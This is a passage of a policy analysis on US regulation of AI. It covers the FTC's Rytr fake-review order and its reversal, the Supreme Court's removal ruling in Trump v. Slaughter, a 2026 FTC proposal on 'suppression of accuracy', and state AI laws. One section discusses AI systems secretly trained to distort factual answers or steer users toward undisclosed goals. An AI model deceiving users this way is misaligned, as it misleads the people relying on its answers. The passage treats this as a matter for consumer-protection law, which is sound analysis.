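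So the FTC had to allege facts that made substantial injury likely, but it did not have to prove that a fake review had already cheated someone. The parties disagreed about whether the alleged facts met that standard. People who generate tens of thousands of reviews probably publish some of them. Still, the FTC had the text of individual reviews and could have searched for them online, and one match would have answered the dissenters' best objection.

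Holyoak also argued that a company is directly liable for deception only if it makes a misrepresentation itself, and that Rytr's users decided whether a review would be favorable and whether to post it. This is a serious objection to the means-and-instrumentalities charge, but it does not apply to the unfairness charge, which does not require a false statement.

Ferguson also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over tools that help people speak, and that under the FTC's theory, the agency could ban Microsoft Word. Consumer Reports replied that no one has a constitutional right to deceive consumers. That applies to a person who posts a fake review, but the proposed order would also stop Rytr from offering a review tool to honest people. A cap on how many reviews the tool could generate would have been easier to defend than a ban.

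### The order and its reversal

The Commission made the order final on December 16, 2024, by a vote of 3–2. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for twenty years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr paid nothing and admitted no violation. It had already withdrawn the feature, and it could keep selling its other writing tools.

In December 2025 Ferguson, by then chair, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to cancel the order, after the White House directed a review of past FTC orders that burden AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gave two grounds. The first was that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5, because it did not show that Rytr knew or had reason to know of illegal use, that anyone was likely to suffer substantial injury, or that the harm outweighed the benefits. The second was that the order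 unduly burdened AI innovation. This ground depends heavily on the first, since the commissioners reasoned that an order not based on a violation protects no one and can only hinder innovation. They did not rely on the First Amendment.

They misread the complaint on an important point. They wrote that it acknowledged honest uses of the tool, including an editable first draft, but the paragraph they cited says only that Rytr generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort." That description fits an efficient tool for fraud at least as well as an honest one.

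Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, objected to condemning a technology because it "potentially could be used in a problematic manner." Consumer Reports had anticipated this objection a year earlier, arguing that Rytr's tool was overwhelmingly likely to deceive people even when customers used it as intended.

No court reviewed either decision. Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the cancellation in 2025, so no one with a stake in the case argued for keeping the order. A later Commission could return to the 2024 theory. Even under its 2025 reasoning, the FTC could act against an AI company that ignored repeated reports of fraud by particular customers, because the company would have reason to know of the fraud. Brookman wants the duty to begin earlier, when a product's design makes abuse likely, but the current Commission rejected that idea on the facts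 of the Rytr complaint.

### The proposed rule on impersonating individuals

The FTC had already tried to write a similar duty into a trade regulation rule. In 2022 it proposed to ban impersonating governments and businesses, and supplying the means to do so. Commenters warned that this would make companies strictly liable for customers they had no reason to suspect. As Ferguson recounts, the agency left suppliers out of the rule it issued in March 2024 and made a new proposal, which would cover a company that "knew or had reason to know" that someone would use its goods or services for impersonation. The FTC also proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals, which would cover scams that use a grandson's cloned voice to ask for bail money.

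Under the proposal, a voice-cloning company that kept serving a known scammer could face civil penalties for a first violation. Ferguson cited the proposal as proof that the agency accepted a knowledge requirement. That requirement also makes the proposal narrower than the duty Brookman describes, since a company with no warning signs could probably still sell voice cloning without checking for consent. The FTC had not adopted the proposal when Khan left in early 2025.

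## The FTC's independence since 2025 and the role of the states

On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, who had both voted for the Rytr order. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities." He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct.

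### The end of removal for cause

The FTC's independence had rested on two provisions of the 1914 act, which barred presidents from removing commissioners without cause and allowed no more than three from any one party. A new president could choose the chair at once but had to wait for a commissioner's term to end, or for one to resign, before appointing a new commissioner. The other party usually held two seats, but the act did not guarantee it any, because a president could leave those seats empty.

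The Supreme Court upheld the limit on removals in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner. It reasoned that the agency's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive branch's. Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya dropped out to look for other work, and Slaughter won in the lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case.

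The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the for-cause limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the Constitution, and the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Supporters of presidential control argue that it makes the agency accountable. FTC commissioners investigate companies, sue them and seek fines, which looks like executive work. If the president cannot remove them, voters have no one in the executive branch to blame for what they do. Smith (2026) stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the ruling gives the same power to "any president." Ferguson and Meador accept this. Vasant and Weingarten (2026) report in *US FTC chair, commissioner concede to leaving quietly if fired*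 that the two told senators in April 2026 they would leave quietly if a Democratic president fired them in 2029.

Critics reply that Congress protected commissioners so they could decide cases without fearing for their jobs. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her September 2025 dissent that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence," according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Cantwell (2026) argued in a letter to Senator Cruz before the April hearing that the agency's structure was for Congress to decide. The main danger for consumer protection is that a commissioner will hesitate to pursue a company the president favors, or will pursue one the president dislikes.

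Minority commissioners can also be useful when they lose a vote. In their Rytr dissents, Ferguson and Holyoak set out much of the reasoning that the FTC adopted a year later. When Ferguson and Meador canceled the order, no Democrat was left on the commission to point out that they had misread the complaint.

Those two are now the only commissioners. In November 2026 Trump withdrew his earlier nominee, David MacNeil, who runs the car accessories company WeatherTech, and nominated Mufarrige, the consumer protection director who had defended the Rytr reversal. Mufarrige would be the third Republican, according to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026). His hearing was on December 1, and the administration wants the Senate to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January. The party limit still bars Trump from giving either of the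 other two seats to a Republican, but he can leave them vacant.

Brookman testified to the Senate two months after the firings. In the section on stronger enforcement bodies, he asked for more staff and legal powers but did not discuss the firings. The FTC had already lost staff and its power to obtain refunds under Section 13(b) while commissioners were still protected from removal, so restoring that protection would not by itself solve either problem.

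### How White House policy reached the Rytr order

In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI a policy goal and called for a plan to achieve it. The resulting AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended reviewing FTC investigations begun under President Biden. It also recommended reviewing the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and changing any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC set aside the Rytr order in response.

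The White House asked the agency to review its orders only for ones that were too hard on AI companies, not for ones that left consumers with too little protection. AI enforcement continued after the review, with later cases over false marketing claims. But the review made settlements look less durable, since Rytr's order was supposed to last twenty years and lasted one. Another company under a long order may now hope that the next president's commissioners will cancel it, and a company that has escaped an order may worry that they will impose one.

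### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In December 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Ferguson and Meador responded in July 2026 by voting 2–0 to seek comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

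In its proposal, the FTC takes the view that AI companies promise users, openly or by implication, that their systems will try to do what the user asks as accurately as the technology allows. If a company secretly trains its system to serve some other goal, users may be misled. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's example of a company that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices." Ordinary errors, often called hallucinations, would not violate Section 5, but deceiving people about how often they occur could.

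A company could avoid liability by telling users what else its system is designed to do. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough.

This goes well beyond the Workado case, in which the FTC could compare an advertised accuracy rate with a test result. Here it would first have to find a promise in general marketing language, then show that the company had designed its product to break that promise.

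The effect on state law is clearest in hiring. Suppose a Denver employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and the developer finds that the system marks down people who have taken time off work, which puts mothers at a disadvantage. To avoid a discrimination claim under Colorado's AI law, the developer adjusts the system to give those gaps less weight. Under the FTC's proposal, the developer may have deceived the employer unless it clearly disclosed the change, and trying to comply with Colorado law would be no defense. The FTC adds that Section 5 may override a state law that requires such deception. If a court agreed, that part of the Colorado law would be unenforceable.

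The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. In the hiring example, if time off work is a poor predictor of how well someone will do the job, giving it less weight should improve the ranking. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado's original law, which the state has since replaced, required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The law did not expressly tell them to build in an ideology.

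### Support and objections

Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021, supports part of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, filed in a personal capacity, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, that good motives do not excuse deception and that a buried disclaimer does not cure it. Sayyed also thinks the FTC is right to separate deliberate steering from hallucinations.

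Sayyed objects to how the FTC would prove deception. The agency relies on slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket," which Sayyed considers the kind of boast it should ignore under its 1983 policy statement. It also cites a figure that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models. The FTC itself accepts that consumers often expect AI systems to balance several goals. Sayyed therefore wants surveys or similar evidence of how people understand each company's claims.

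Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. The FTC's examples of improper steering concern equity, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology," while it exempts refusals made for cybersecurity reasons. But a user who encounters an undisclosed safety limit also doesn't get what they asked for. A neutral rule would be easier to defend and would also cover a shopping assistant that secretly favored its owner's products.

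Some critics object on First Amendment grounds. Zac Morgan, a lawyer quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026), says the agency may not act as a "Federal Truth Commission." The digital rights group EFF also accuses the FTC of trying to regulate lawful speech. Ferguson had raised a similar objection to the Rytr complaint. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That defense works for a specific false promise about a product, but it is much weaker if the agency has to decide which answer to a disputed historical question is accurate.

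The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the whole proposal, partly because it thinks adopting a political agenda damages the agency's credibility as an independent body. On the other side, Elliot (2026), in *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left*, argues that users have a right to know a model's agenda. That is a fair case for disclosure, but it does not show that the FTC has identified the right expectations or can override state law.

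The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final policy statement would not bind companies, so the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case.

Brookman's two testimonies and the Rytr comment predate the proposal, so they do not address it. His argument about toolmakers uses the unfairness test and mainly concerns people harmed by a company's customers. The FTC's proposal uses deception, takes no position on unfairness and mainly concerns the customers themselves. The two approaches could conflict. If a chatbot company quietly limited requests for fake reviews, as Consumer Reports would like, it would be steering the system away from what the user asked for. The FTC would probably not object, since it exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, such as fraud.

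The agency's standard of evidence has also shifted. In the Rytr case, Ferguson objected that the FTC had not identified one published fake review. According to Sayyed, the new proposal's claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts is based on a single news report about an employee's remarks. A nonbinding statement can reasonably rest on less evidence than a complaint, but the FTC would need far more to win a case.

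### Brookman's case for state laws

In May 2025 the House was considering a budget provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Brookman told the Senate that Consumer Reports strongly opposed it. He argued that using the term "AI" should not be "carte blanche to avoid any regulation," and that states had led on privacy and other technology issues while Congress failed to act. More than half of states had banned the use of AI to make nonconsensual pornographic images, for example, and California had required AI companies to offer tools for detecting deepfakes. The moratorium would have undone many such protections without replacing them with federal ones.

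States could also take up the theory that the FTC abandoned in the Rytr case. Brookman said that enforcement under state consumer protection laws comparable to Section 5 could clarify toolmakers' responsibility. The FTC's reversal does not bind state attorneys general. But courts in many states look to the agency's interpretations when they apply their own laws, so a company would cite the reversal in its defense.

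The usual reply is that differing state laws burden developers. The FTC complained of a "patchwork" when it announced its 2026 proposal, and Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) says the administration aims to avoid "50 discordant state-level frameworks." A developer usually sells the same model across the country. If two states define discrimination differently or require different audits, the developer has to satisfy both or withdraw from one, and small companies can least afford the lawyers needed to comply.

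Brookman answered that states had passed relatively few laws specifically about AI. That claim described 2025 and gets weaker as states pass more laws. His point that the moratorium included no federal replacement is stronger, because Congress could instead relieve developers of conflicting rules by setting a national standard. The burden of complying with different state laws also depends on their subject. Bans on nonconsensual deepfakes require much the same of a company in every state, while rules for hiring software may not.

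Brookman does not reject every federal law that would displace state ones. He said the NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill against unauthorized digital replicas of people that would broadly preempt state laws, could be effective with amendments, but he objected that it would exempt most makers of replica tools from responsibility. Consumer Reports has also supported state action on discrimination, urging Colorado to enact its original AI law in 2024 and then to strengthen it. Gedye, who signed the Rytr comment with Brookman, served on the state task force that considered revisions.

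On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, adopting an amendment proposed by Marsha Blackburn, who had chaired the hearing where Brookman testified. The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Besides the FTC statement, Executive Order 14365 called for a recommendation to Congress on federal preemption and for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

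Even some groups that favor light regulation doubt that the FTC's approach would help. In *Public Comment re*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) argue that replacing many regulators with one solves little if the burden on innovation and expression remains.

The legal case for preemption by policy statement is also weak. Sayyed points out that a company can follow Colorado's law and tell its users so, which would satisfy the FTC's disclosure test and remove the conflict. Arnold & Porter note that the agency could still call the state law an obstacle to federal policy, because companies may find it hard to fully disclose the changes they make to comply. But a court would have to accept that argument, and none had tested it when they wrote in July 2026. Until one does, a company that ignores Colorado's law because of the FTC's proposal risks a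 state lawsuit.
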